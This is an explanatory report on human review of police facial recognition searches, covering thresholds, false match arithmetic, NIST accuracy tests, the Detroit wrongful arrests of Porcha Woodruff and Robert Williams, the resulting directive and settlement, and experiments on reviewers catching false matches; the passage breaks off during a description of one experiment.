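# Human Oversight of Police Facial Recognition: Examiners, Probe Images, Reference Databases and Emergency Authorisation

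## How a police face search works and where people check it

Police use facial recognition software to identify unknown people. An officer submits a picture of the person, and the software compares it with a database of named photographs and returns the most similar faces. Police in many countries use it to investigate crimes recorded on camera, and some also use it to scan crowds. Almost every rulebook requires a person to check the result before anyone acts on it, and this check is what lawmakers and police chiefs usually mean by "human oversight".

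Several people may check a face search, each working from different material. A search made after a crime (a retrospective search) may pass through an examiner, a second reviewer, a supervisor, the investigator, a prosecutor and a judge, though not every department uses all of them.

### From the probe image to the candidate list

The search starts with the probe image, the picture of the unknown person. It is often a frame from a security camera, doorbell or phone. Whoever picks the frame influences the result, because a minute of video may hold one sharp frontal view and a hundred blurred ones. In *Face Recognition*, a lecture from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Patrick Grother (2026) uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of pose, lighting, resolution and blur within which the software works well. Outside that range, the software more often misses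 the right person and more often matches strangers.

The software finds the face in the image, straightens it and feeds it through a neural network, which turns it into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and different ones for photographs of different people. The police system already holds a template for every photograph in the reference database, the collection of stored, named pictures. It compares the new template with each stored template and calculates a numerical similarity score for each comparison.

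Each algorithm scores similarity on its own scale, and the score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person. Grother gives the scores of four algorithms for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia gave 6803.72 and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score, but it failed to match the pictures because about two in a thousand pairs of different people would score that high on it.

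The owner of the system sets a threshold, and comparisons that score above it count as possible matches. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but misses more true matches. Choosing the threshold is a policy decision, usually made long before the case at hand.

The examiner then receives a candidate list, with the most similar faces ranked by score. The software can limit the list by a minimum score or by a fixed length. In Grother's illustration, a search produces scores of 3.142, 2.998, 1.626 and so on down to 0.016 in eighth place. A threshold of 3.0 returns one face, while a fixed length of eight returns eight, including the one scoring 0.016.

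The difference matters most when the culprit is not in the database. A search with a threshold can then return no candidates, but a search for a fixed number of candidates always returns a full list of innocent people. Grother therefore puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in fixed-length searches at 100%, and the examiner alone has to reject every face. NIST (2021) calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and one with a threshold "identification", and Grother shows police investigations using a fixed number of candidates. That number can be large. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) mentions a Michigan State Police list of 243 faces.

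In a hybrid approach, the operator can lower the threshold when a search returns nothing. Grother gives the example of a search with the product of Clearview AI, an American company, which may return nothing at a threshold of 45 but two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8, at a threshold of 42. An operator who keeps lowering the threshold until a face appears has more or less recreated the fixed-length list.

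### Ten million photographs and a false match rate of one in a million

A false match rate of one in a million applies to each comparison. A single search compares the probe image with every photograph in the database, so the chance of a false match rises with the size of the database.

Take a reference database of 10 million photographs and a threshold that gives a false match rate of one in a million. Suppose the culprit is not in it. Then all 10 million comparisons are between different people, and the expected number that score above the threshold is:

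10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

So the police receive about ten innocent candidates, plus the culprit if their photograph is in the database and scores above the threshold. A true match usually scores well above the rest when both photographs are good, but it may not when the probe image is poor.

The chance that a search of this kind returns at least one false candidate is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate and N is the number of photographs. Here the chance is about 99.995%, so roughly one search in 22,000 would correctly return no candidates. To reduce that chance to one in a thousand, the owner would need a false match rate of about one in ten billion.

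The example rests on some assumptions:

- The system returns everyone above the threshold, with no limit on the length of the list.
- Each person has one photograph in the database, and the culprit has no twin there.
- The rate of one in a million holds for images as good or bad as the ones in this search.
- The rate does not change with the size of the database. Grother notes that some algorithms break this rule and keep false positives roughly constant as the database grows, in which case the simple multiplication gives too high a number.
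- The average rate across all the comparisons in this search really is one in a million. (The figure of 22,000 also needs the comparisons to be independent of each other. The average of ten does not.)

The last of these is probably the least reliable, because false match rates vary widely between groups of people. Grother reports that one 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics, at a single threshold, had a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and about 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

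The make-up of the database also affects the number of false positives. In another of Grother's examples, a database holds 20,000 people from a group with a false match rate of one in 100,000 and 80,000 people from a group with a rate of one in 10 million. Police search for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the database. They can expect 200 false positives in the smaller group and 8 in the larger.

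### What each person can see

The examiner sees the probe image and the candidates' photographs, usually side by side and often with ranks and scores, but does not know whether the culprit is in the database. The result is a correct hit, no decision or a false positive. Grother lists training, aptitude, fatigue, the time allowed, the display and any case information the examiner has among the factors that affect the outcome.

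Software is now far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces. Grother thinks people may still be better at ruling someone out, for example by spotting a small feature that appears in only one picture, and at telling twins apart. This suggests that an examiner is most useful when looking for reasons to reject a candidate. A ranked list encourages examiners to look for reasons to accept one instead, as does automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement). Examiners make mistakes at this task, and how many false matches they catch depends partly on the software and its settings, according to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026).

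A second reviewer normally looks at the same two pictures. How much this adds depends on whether the reviewer knows the first examiner's decision and on why the first examiner went wrong. Suppose each of them passes one false match in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one false match in a hundred gets past both. If both go wrong because the innocent person looks like the culprit, the figure stays close to one in ten. Software that searches millions of faces for the closest resemblance tends to cause these shared mistakes.

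The supervisor mostly has the paperwork, which gives the offence, the reason for the search and the examiner's conclusion, perhaps with the two pictures attached. This is enough to tell whether the rules allowed the search, but it is a much weaker basis for judging whether the faces match, particularly for a supervisor without training in face comparison.

The investigator receives a name and a photograph, generally with a warning that the match is an investigative lead, which police may follow up but may not treat as an identification. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, has such a policy, according to a complaint summarised in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The investigator may never see the other candidates, their scores or any doubts the examiner had. But the investigator has the rest of the case, including the full video,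 the witnesses and the means to find out where the candidate was at the time, and so is best placed to look for corroboration, meaning evidence of guilt that does not derive from the face match.

A photo lineup, in which a witness picks from photographs of one suspect and several people known to be innocent, is weak corroboration of a face search match. The software selected the suspect for looking like the culprit, so a witness who remembers the culprit has good reason to pick the suspect even when the suspect is innocent. Police have relied on lineups anyway. Timilehin Ojo's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* cites the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as reporting that police wrongly arrested at least seven people after putting them in lineups because the software had flagged them.

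The prosecutor works from the investigator's file and can question the match only if the file mentions it. A judge considering an arrest warrant in the United States has even less information, typically only a sworn statement from the police, with no one to argue the other side. If that statement describes the lineup but omits the face search that led to it, the eyewitness identification looks independent to the judge. Police can often arrest without a warrant, and then no judge considers the evidence until after the arrest.

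So the people who compare the two faces closely know little about the case, and those who can bring charges or issue a warrant may never see the faces.

### How a live search differs

In live facial recognition, cameras scan passers-by and the software immediately compares each face with a watchlist, the reference database loaded for that deployment. No investigator chooses the best frame. The system has to use a similarity threshold, because returning a fixed-length list of candidates for each face would produce an alert for everyone who walked past.

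An officer who receives an alert typically sees the camera image next to the watchlist photograph and has seconds to decide whether to stop the person. There is rarely time for a second reviewer, and Grother rates people well below software under conditions such as time pressure and fatigue. Unlike an examiner at a desk, the officer can question the person or ask for identification, but a mistake also harms that person immediately.

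Watchlists are much smaller than police photograph databases, but they are searched far more often, and almost nobody scanned is on the list. Grother gives the example of a casino with a watchlist of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. Each visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off a false alert, so 10,000 visitors a day would set off five.

The same arithmetic suggests how strict real systems have to be. Ojo reports that in February 2026 the UK Border Force scanned thousands of ferry passengers against a watchlist of 6,535 suspected immigration offenders and got no matches. At a false match rate of one in a million, the system should have produced six or seven false alerts per thousand passengers. Presumably the threshold was much stricter, which also makes it easier for someone on the list to pass unnoticed. By Ojo's figures, London's Metropolitan Police scanned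 around 4 million faces in a year. At that volume, even one false alert per 100,000 faces would produce about 40 false alerts a year.

### Four faults in a reference database

Both kinds of search depend on the integrity of the reference database. Four faults can undermine it:

- A photograph has the wrong name on it. The software may find the right face and return the wrong person. An examiner who compares the pictures will approve the match, because the faces do match. Grother lists labelling errors, with one person stored under two identities, as a cause of high scores between supposedly different people even in NIST's own test data.
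- The database contains a record that someone should have deleted, such as a photograph past its legal retention period or an entry for a warrant that a court has withdrawn. Here the match and the name may both be correct, and the police still have no good reason to act.
- A photograph is too old or too poor to compare. Grother reports a test of a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm on a database of 1.6 million people. Ten years after enrolment as young teenagers, 15.5% of searches for women and 22.3% of searches for men failed. Low-resolution pictures can also score highly against strangers.
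- The culprit is missing. This is the situation in the example of 10 million photographs, and better record-keeping cannot cure it, because no police database holds everyone.

A more careful comparison of faces might catch the third fault and some of the false candidates caused by the fourth. It will not catch a wrong name or an expired record, so someone has to check the record itself for those.

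### How accurate the software is

The best public measurements come from NIST, which tests algorithms that developers submit, using images the developers do not have. NIST calls these tests the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (until a few years ago, the Face Recognition Vendor Test). It reports two error rates. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return someone above the threshold.

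The leading algorithms are very accurate. In July 2024 an NEC algorithm missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a false positive identification rate of 0.1%, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one against 12 million identities, and that it had cut errors in the visa and border test by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. The announcement doesn't give error rates for the mugshot searches.

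In a more informal demonstration, Grother's own 2004 portrait is placed among those of 12 million other people and searched for using later and worse pictures. In 2026, algorithms could return the portrait in first place even when the search picture was a full profile view. Searches with a few pictures still failed, including one where the portrait was not among the top 50 results.

These results come mostly from good photographs. The main test set in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) held 26.6 million "reasonably well-controlled" portraits of 12.3 million people. The smaller sets held 3.2 million webcam images, 2.5 million pictures by photojournalists and amateurs, and 200,000 side views. NIST later removed some unsuitable images from its mugshot tests, including profile views, tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts, and every algorithm's miss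 rate fell.

A search with a frame from a shop camera is a harder task, so the 0.15% miss rate should not be applied to it. The low false positive rate does not apply either if the police use a list of fixed length, because NIST measured it with a strict threshold. Even in the 2019 tests, for at least 5% of images the right person often came first with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones, and NIST (2019) concluded that a human had to decide. NIST's figures also cover only the software, not the examiner or anyone later in the process.

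### Known wrongful arrests

There is no comparable measurement for the whole process, software and people together, but there is a tally of American cases in which police arrested the wrong person after a false match. A complaint filed in Florida in June 2026 puts it at fifteen. The ACLU's list stood at fourteen in April, according to Ojo. The number may have grown since. In October, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reported several wrongful arrests by the city's police.

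Other counts are lower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine documented cases as of March 2026, although Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* had already counted ten in August 2025, nine of them involving Black people. The compilers presumably define a case differently.

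The fifteen wrongful arrests can't be turned into an error rate because nobody has a national total of searches. Fifteen in 10,000 searches would be an alarming rate, 1,000 times higher than fifteen in 10 million.

The fifteen are also only the errors that came to light. According to the AI Incident Database, which draws on a Washington Post investigation, some of the people arrested did not know that police had used facial recognition. Someone who doesn't know this has no reason to challenge the match. Cases can also take years to surface. The ACLU's fourteenth was about five years old when it was published in 2026. Several people on the ACLU's list were accused of crimes in states they had never visited, which gave them a strong alibi. An innocent person who lives a few streets from the scene and was home alone that evening would find it much harder to prove the match was wrong, so their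 case would be much less likely to reach the list.

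## Detroit: three reviewers approved a wrong match

Three of the known wrongful arrests happened in Detroit, where police misidentified Robert Williams and Michael Oliver in 2019 and Porcha Woodruff in 2023. By the time of Woodruff's arrest, the department required two examiners and a supervisor to agree on a match before the investigator received it. In her case, three people agreed on a wrong match.

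The fullest account of what happened is the *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), in which Judge Judith Levy of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled on Woodruff's lawsuit against the officer in charge of the case.

### The search

On the evening of 29 January 2023 a man phoned the police from a Detroit liquor store to report that someone had taken his car at gunpoint. He had spent part of the day with a woman he didn't know. They had been drinking, he had passed out, and he thought she might have drugged him. When he dropped her off she got into a black Tahoe, and a man got out of it and robbed him. He described the woman as Black and slim, about 5 feet 4 inches tall, with long brown and blond hair.

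Two days later he told Officer LaShauntia Oliver, who had taken on the case, that a woman had returned his stolen phone to a petrol station. Oliver watched the petrol station's video and thought the woman fitted his description. On 1 February she sent stills to the department's Crime Intelligence Unit and asked for a face search.

The probe image was poor. It was a screenshot from a security camera, not in high definition, and a hat hid the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline.

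Investigator Nathan Howell ran the search the next day. It returned 73 candidates, and Howell chose Woodruff as the investigative lead. Kamrin Dean, a crime analyst, reviewed the choice, and David Collins, the unit's executive manager, confirmed it.

Levy found no evidence of how Howell narrowed 73 faces to one. Oliver's lawyers attributed the choice to FBI training in face comparison, but the documents they cited described neither the training nor the method. The department's rules at the time required a report that would "detail how the examiner came to their conclusion". Either nobody wrote that explanation or the court never received it.

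The two later reviews were probably weaker than they sound. Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2024), a set of slides for the city's Board of Police Commissioners, says that a second analyst looks at the results if the first has found a possible candidate, and a supervisor looks if the second analyst agrees. So both later reviewers know that a colleague has already said yes. The department could instead have given Dean the 73 faces without Howell's answer, to see whether Dean picked the same woman. Nothing in the court's account suggests that it did.

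The woman police were looking for may not have been in the database, which the ACLU told the court held only Michigan arrest photographs. The reviewers were comparing faces, so they could not have noticed that Woodruff was pregnant, as someone who saw her in person could have.

### The lineup

On the day of the search, the police also found the stolen car and arrested the man driving it. When officers showed him a picture of the woman, he called her Trinidad and said they were Facebook friends. The victim gave the same name that day. This was a promising lead, and it pointed to someone who did not go by Porcha. The court's account mentions no attempt to look for her among the driver's Facebook friends.

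Instead, on 3 February, the police showed the victim a photo lineup that included Woodruff. Another detective had chosen the pictures. Woodruff's was a mugshot taken eight years earlier, in 2015, and was different from the photograph that the search had returned. The victim picked it and explained that he had spent several hours with the woman. Oliver, who was present, asked if he was sure, and he said yes.

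A lineup is weak support for a software match based on appearance, and this one had other weaknesses. The witness believed he had been under the influence of a drug for part of the time he described. The officer in charge was present while he chose. The witness was also told in writing that an uninvolved person would not face charges or police action just because he had selected them, which may have made a doubtful choice feel harmless. The next day Oliver applied for a warrant, and she later gave the witness's identification as a main reason.

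### The warrant

Before writing the request, Oliver read Woodruff's criminal history, which recorded a tattoo on the upper right arm. She had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video, but she left this difference and the age of the lineup photograph out of the request. Levy thought that leaving out the tattoo might have been negligent, but saw several innocent explanations for the difference, such as a tattoo too small or faded to show on camera, though Woodruff's tattoo was in fact a large rose.

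Police captain Anthony O'Rourke approved the request, Garrett Garcia of the Wayne County Prosecutor's Office authorised it, and a magistrate signed the warrant. The court's account does not mention any of them looking beyond the paperwork, and they could not have spotted the tattoo or the old photograph from that alone.

None of the people who approved the match or the warrant appears to have seen Woodruff in person. She was 34 weeks pregnant the day after her arrest, so about 31 weeks pregnant on the night of the carjacking. The victim, who spent hours with the culprit, described a slim woman and did not mention a pregnancy. Woodruff's lawyer argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have cleared her. Levy ruled that the lawyer had cited no law requiring Oliver to make the drive, and found for the officer. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the lawyer said that Woodruff would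 appeal and that Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling.

Police could have found out more about her without much difficulty. The team that made the arrest received a file with her address, her business's Facebook page and additional photographs.

### After the arrest

Officers arrested Woodruff at home on the morning of 16 February. Oliver saw her at the detention centre and realised at once that she was the wrong woman, but the case continued.

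Oliver phoned a superior, who told her to keep the questioning short and ask about an alibi. Oliver believed she could not disregard a valid warrant, so she questioned Woodruff, who was then put in a cell. Oliver tried but failed to reach the prosecutor's office. At the court hearing that day, she told the magistrate the police had the wrong person. The magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant, and set a personal bond of $100,000, which let Woodruff go home on a promise to return. Woodruff left at seven in the evening and went to hospital, where staff treated her for contractions until about three in the morning.

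Oliver told Garcia about the mistake the next day. Yet on 18 February she applied for a warrant to obtain Woodruff's phone records, again without mentioning the pregnancy. She later said she had wanted to check the phone to "clear her even more". A prosecutor approved the application and a judge signed it, but the police never carried out the search. On 27 February a different prosecutor told the court that he had no information about a mistaken identity.

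The charges lasted until 7 March, 19 days after Oliver had recognised the error. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the prosecutor's office said it dropped them because the victim had not come to court, rather than because of the error. By then the officer who knew most about the case could not end it, and those who could were relying on other people, who had not always passed on what they knew.

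### The arrest of Robert Williams

The earlier Williams case began with a 2018 theft from a Shinola shop in downtown Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran the search on an image from the shop's video. The search returned the 243 candidates mentioned in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, and the examiner chose the ninth.

The software had rated eight other people as more similar to the thief than the person the examiner chose, so anyone checking the choice would need to know why the examiner passed over them. Choosing the ninth face is not a mistake in itself, because an examiner who always took the first would add nothing to the software.

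Detroit police then showed photographs of six people to a Shinola employee, who picked Williams. The employee had not been in the shop during the theft and knew the thief only from the surveillance video, BridgeDetroit reports. The employee was therefore doing roughly what the examiner had done, comparing a photograph with a recording, presumably with less training. Officers handcuffed Williams on his front lawn while his wife and two young daughters watched, according to the ACLU of Michigan (2023). The city later paid him $300,000.

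Michael Oliver's case had a visible warning sign too. He had tattoos covering both arms, and the man in the probe image did not.

### Whether the software or the investigation failed

James White, then Detroit's police chief, argued in August 2023 that the investigation of Woodruff, not the software, had failed. A good deal of evidence supports this. The software produced a list of similar faces, as designed, and the department's rules described any result as only a lead. Oliver had a name, Trinidad; a man in custody who said he knew the woman; and an address where she could have checked her suspect. White said that police would in future need other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

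In the same month, however, White acknowledged that police can taint a lineup by including the person who looks most like the suspect. This makes the two failures harder to separate, since the lineup went wrong partly because of how the software selects people.

The ACLU built on that point in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of Woodruff. It argued that a search with a poor image is unreliable, that human review may fail to correct the errors or may even add to them, and that a lineup is likely to confirm a false match. Levy discussed these arguments with some sympathy but did not rule on them, because Woodruff had declined to adopt them. In response to the arrest, the ACLU of Michigan said Detroit should stop using the technology. One of its lawyers, Ramis Wadood, told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the number of searches "should be zero",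 because studies had shown the software to be unreliable, especially for people with darker skin. The police replied that the technology was useful for identifying suspects, despite its challenges.

White was right about what would have prevented this particular arrest, but Woodruff was lucky, in a sense, to have such obvious proof that she was the wrong person. Without her pregnancy and tattoo, police visiting her house might have learned only that she resembled the woman in the video. Better detective work would still have helped, but detectives would have had to look for evidence linking her to the crime, not just for a reason to rule her out.

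### Directive 307.5 in 2019 and 2023

Detroit's police bought face search software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. The first version of Directive 307.5, Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2019), took effect on 19 September 2019. It allowed searches only with still images and only in investigations of robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. It would not have allowed the police to search for the Shinola thief.

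An examiner who found a lead needed written agreement from at least one other examiner and a supervisor. The investigator then had to continue with "a thorough and comprehensive investigation", but the directive did not specify what evidence the investigator needed before an arrest, and it had no rules on lineups. Its detailed checks all applied to the match, and Howell, Dean and Collins had gone through them.

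The next version, in the Detroit Police Department's *Transmittal of Written Directive*, is dated 10 August 2023, days after Woodruff's lawsuit became public. Investigators now needed written approval from both their own commanding officer and the commanding officer of Investigative Operations before making an arrest or asking the prosecutor for a warrant. Police also had to establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, by methods other than facial recognition.

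The directive left a large gap because it listed "eyewitness testimony" among the acceptable methods. The police case against Woodruff, a match followed by a lineup identification, could arguably still have passed. White had also announced that officers could no longer use images from a face search in a lineup, but that would not have helped Woodruff because her lineup used a different photograph of her.

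The requirement for two commanders also changes less than it appears to, because a captain had already approved the warrant for Woodruff. A second signature helps if the second commander asks what evidence there is besides the match, but it does little if both commanders read the same summary.

### The 2024 settlement

Williams had sued the city in April 2021, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The ACLU of Michigan, which represented him, says settlement talks began in September 2023, after the publicity over Woodruff. The agreement took effect on 28 June 2024 with the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). The city agreed to a stricter version of Directive 307.5 and to new rules on lineups, without admitting liability.

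The new text closed the gap left in 2023. Police may not arrest someone or ask for a warrant based only on a face match and a lineup identification. They need "additional independent reliable evidence".

Directive 203.11 covers the lineup itself. Several of its rules deal with things that went wrong for Woodruff or Williams:

- Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must make sure that there is reliable, independent evidence against the suspect. A face match alone does not count. In the court's account, the police had nothing else that pointed to Woodruff when they held hers.
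- The witness must have seen the culprit in person, which the Shinola employee had not.
- The photographs must date from around the time of the crime, and none may come from a face search.
- The officer showing the photographs must not know which one is the suspect, and nobody who does know may be present.
- The witness sees the photographs one at a time and records how confident they are. Officers must film the procedure if they can.
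- Officers may not tell the witness that facial recognition played any part. A witness who knew might trust the computer over their own memory.

The settlement also changed what the people approving a warrant can see. The investigator must attach the examiner's report to any warrant request that names the person in it, and must give the prosecutor the report in any case that leads to charges. The report has to show the probe image before and after any editing and list the features that make it less reliable, such as low light or a partly covered face. It also gives the date of the matching photograph, and the number and dates of any other photographs of that person in the database. If the software returned one old picture of someone and ranked several recent ones much lower, there is reason to doubt the match.

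The standard form for this report has a space for the number of candidates the search returned. On the last page, the investigator ticks boxes for further evidence (DNA, fingerprints, phone records, social media records and witness statements), and the two commanders each mark the case as approved or denied. But the 2024 directive no longer contains the sentence requiring an explanation of how the examiner reached the conclusion. A prosecutor with a case like Woodruff's could now learn that the search had returned 73 candidates without finding out why the examiner chose her.

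Detectives must also take training on how a face search works and what makes a probe image unreliable. The course for detectives in units that use the technology has to cover the studies showing lower accuracy for people with darker skin.

The court can enforce the agreement for four years, until June 2028, and during that time the department may not propose changes that weaken the new protections. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls the rules the best in the country for police who insist on using facial recognition, though the ACLU still considers the technology deeply problematic in any form.

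### Image quality and emergencies

The 2019 and 2023 versions left examiners to judge the quality of the probe image. They described examiners as "qualified to assess image quality and appropriateness for facial recognition searches" but set no standard for them to apply.

The 2024 version is stricter. Before a search, the examiner must fill in a form that includes "a description of the probe image quality". The unit must reject a request if "the quality of the probe image is unsuitable for Facial Recognition". Each report must also include a warning that errors increase as image quality falls, and that a result "will always be false when the suspect does not have a photo" in the database.

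The rule on rejecting images sets no minimum resolution, no maximum angle and no limit on how much of the face may be hidden, so the decision still depends on the examiner's judgement. It is hard to tell whether an examiner today would have to reject the picture of the woman in the hat. The examiner would at least have to record that the hat covered part of her face, and the prosecutor would see that note.

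The 2019 and 2023 directives have no emergency clause, and neither do the 2024 rules on requesting and running a search. An urgent murder case needs review by two examiners and a supervisor, like any other case. The 2024 report form comes closest to an exception. It lists a second reason for a search besides reasonable suspicion of a serious crime, "Physical Incapacity/Mental Incapacity/At-Risk Person/Deceased Person (Homicide Only)", but ticking that box does not remove any of the approvals.

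The lineup rules make some allowance for urgency. If a suspect is in custody, police must normally hold a live lineup, but they may use photographs when "the nature of the case requires immediate identification". The supervisor must still first confirm that there is independent evidence.

### The audit

The settlement gave the department 180 days, or until about the end of 2024, to review its old cases. The department's Civil Rights Division had to find every case from February 2017 to 10 August 2023 in which a face search produced a lead and an arrest or warrant followed. It also had to record whether the police had held a lineup in each case and what independent evidence they had. If an arrest or warrant rested only on a match, or only on a match and a lineup, the department had to tell the prosecutor.

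In April 2026 a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete, but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings. Without that summary, outsiders cannot tell how many other people the police arrested on evidence like that against Woodruff, or whether any of them went to prison.

The department also told BridgeDetroit that it had no figures on how often facial recognition had led to an arrest or conviction, even though the audit should have produced a list of the arrests up to August 2023.

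### How many searches Detroit makes

Detroit publishes more about its searches than most police departments seem to, because the directive requires a weekly report to the Board of Police Commissioners. The numbers have fallen sharply:

| Year | Searches | Possible matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | about 69 |
| 2021 | 136 | not available |
| 2023 | 102 | 40 |
| 2024 | 27 | 15 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 |
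| 2026, to 15 February | 0 | 0 |

The 2020 figures come from BridgeDetroit, which reported that 60% of requests led to a possible match. The 2021 figure, the highest on record, comes from Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025), although the department later gave BridgeDetroit a total of 28 for 2024. The last two rows come from the 2025 and 2026 editions of the department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition*, the first of which runs to 28 December. Both editions list no violations of the policy.

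The nine searches in 2025 concerned three murders, three robberies and three aggravated assaults. All nine probe images showed Black men, and seven came from security cameras.

The department attributes the fall to the stricter rules. Those rules probably mattered, though the August 2023 version may explain part of the fall, since searches had already dropped to 27 in a year that was half over when the settlement took effect. Investigators may have stopped submitting poor images and weak cases. They may also have decided that a lead is not worth the paperwork when they need independent evidence anyway, in which case some useful searches have been lost too. Detroit can still ask the Michigan State Police to run searches on its behalf, but the department says that its reports to the board include those requests.

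The figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the process goes wrong, which is impossible nationally. In 2023 the police made 102 searches and got 40 possible matches. At least one of the 40 (2.5%), the match to Woodruff, led to the arrest of an innocent person. One case is too few for a reliable rate, and 2.5% is a minimum because nobody has published what happened to the other 39.

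## Experiments on how well people catch the software's errors

Unlike Detroit's records, experiments can show how often reviewers approve a wrong match, because the researchers already know which photographs show the same person.

### False matches from four commercial algorithms

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested people on real errors made by commercial software. They ran four algorithms on 2,290 passport-style photographs of 2,087 people, about nine million comparisons in all, and looked for pairs of different people with high similarity scores, excluding twins. They then sorted these false matches into three bands by how strict a threshold each would pass, and took the three highest-scoring pairs in each band for each algorithm.

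Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs from one algorithm on a tablet. Nine pairs showed two different people, and three showed the same person twice. The volunteers had no time limit and did not know what the algorithm had decided. They answered on a seven-point scale of certainty, and the researchers counted "I am not sure" as a rejection.

| Band | Pair passes at a false match rate of | Pair fails at a false match rate of | Share that reviewers accepted |
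|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| Middle | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| Higher | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 21% |

(The figure for the middle band follows from the paper's measures of sensitivity and bias.)

Untrained people caught roughly four in five of even the hardest false matches, which is the best evidence that human review is worthwhile. But their error rate more than doubled from the lower band to the higher one.

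This happens because a stricter threshold discards the false matches with the lowest scores, which tend to be the easiest for people to spot. The false matches that remain are the pairs of strangers the software rates most similar, and many of them look alike to people too. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found a moderate correlation of 0.54 between people's similarity ratings and one algorithm's scores for pairs showing the same person. The correlation was 0.43 for pairs showing different people, but there were only 16 such pairs, so that figure could be due to chance.

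A stricter threshold still leaves fewer errors in total. Tightening it from a false match rate of one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 removes about 99% of the false matches, while the share of the remaining ones that reviewers accept rises about two and a half times. Police therefore have no reason to loosen the threshold to help reviewers, but they can't expect reviewers to catch the same share of errors at every threshold.

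The choice of algorithm also mattered. All four missed no more than 1% of true matches at any of the settings, so they would look much the same on an ordinary accuracy test. But in the higher band, by the paper's figures, reviewers accepted about 29% of one algorithm's false matches and about 17% of another's. A police force could in principle buy the software whose mistakes people are best at catching. Edakoth and colleagues recommend considering this, and note that the international standards for testing biometric systems do not cover it.

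Reviewers also rejected a third of the pairs that did show the same person. Most of the pairs they saw were of different people, which may have made them readier to say "different" and so made the 21% figure too low.

### Ten candidates after a review

Take again the search of 10 million photographs at a false match rate of one in a million, with the culprit missing from the database. It returns about ten innocent candidates. If a reviewer accepts each of them with a probability of 21%, the chance that at least one gets through is:

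1 − (1 − 0.21)^10 = 1 − 0.79^10 ≈ 0.905

There is about a 90% chance that the reviewer accepts at least one false candidate, and the average is two. At the lower band's rate of 8.5%, the chance would still be about 59%. It would fall below 10% only if the reviewer accepted no more than about one false candidate in a hundred.

If the culprit is in the database and scores above the threshold, the list has eleven names, including the culprit's. The reviewer accepts the culprit 67% of the time and, on average, about 2.1 innocent people, so the review raises the proportion of candidates who are the culprit from one in eleven to roughly one in four. A candidate who passes the review is still more likely to be innocent than not.

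The calculation assumes that the ten decisions are independent, but they probably aren't. A lenient reviewer may accept several candidates and a strict one none, which would lower the chance of at least one error below 90%, though the average would still be two errors. The volunteers also judged each pair separately, whereas an examiner with a candidate list can compare the candidates with each other and usually reports at most one. Training should also reduce errors.

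Other differences make 90% look optimistic. The photographs in the experiment were sharp, frontal and evenly lit, while frames from shop cameras usually aren't. The pairs in the higher band also scored below the one-in-a-million threshold, whereas all ten candidates in the example score above it. Edakoth and colleagues had too few false matches above the threshold to test, but they expect people to do worse on them.

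### Reviewers who already know the answer

Unlike the 801 volunteers, a police examiner knows that the software rated every face on the list highly.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how knowing an earlier decision about two faces affects people's own judgements. They recruited 376 volunteers, gave each of them 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, and excluded 33 who failed a check with celebrity faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and read that a computer or another human had made that decision. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other.

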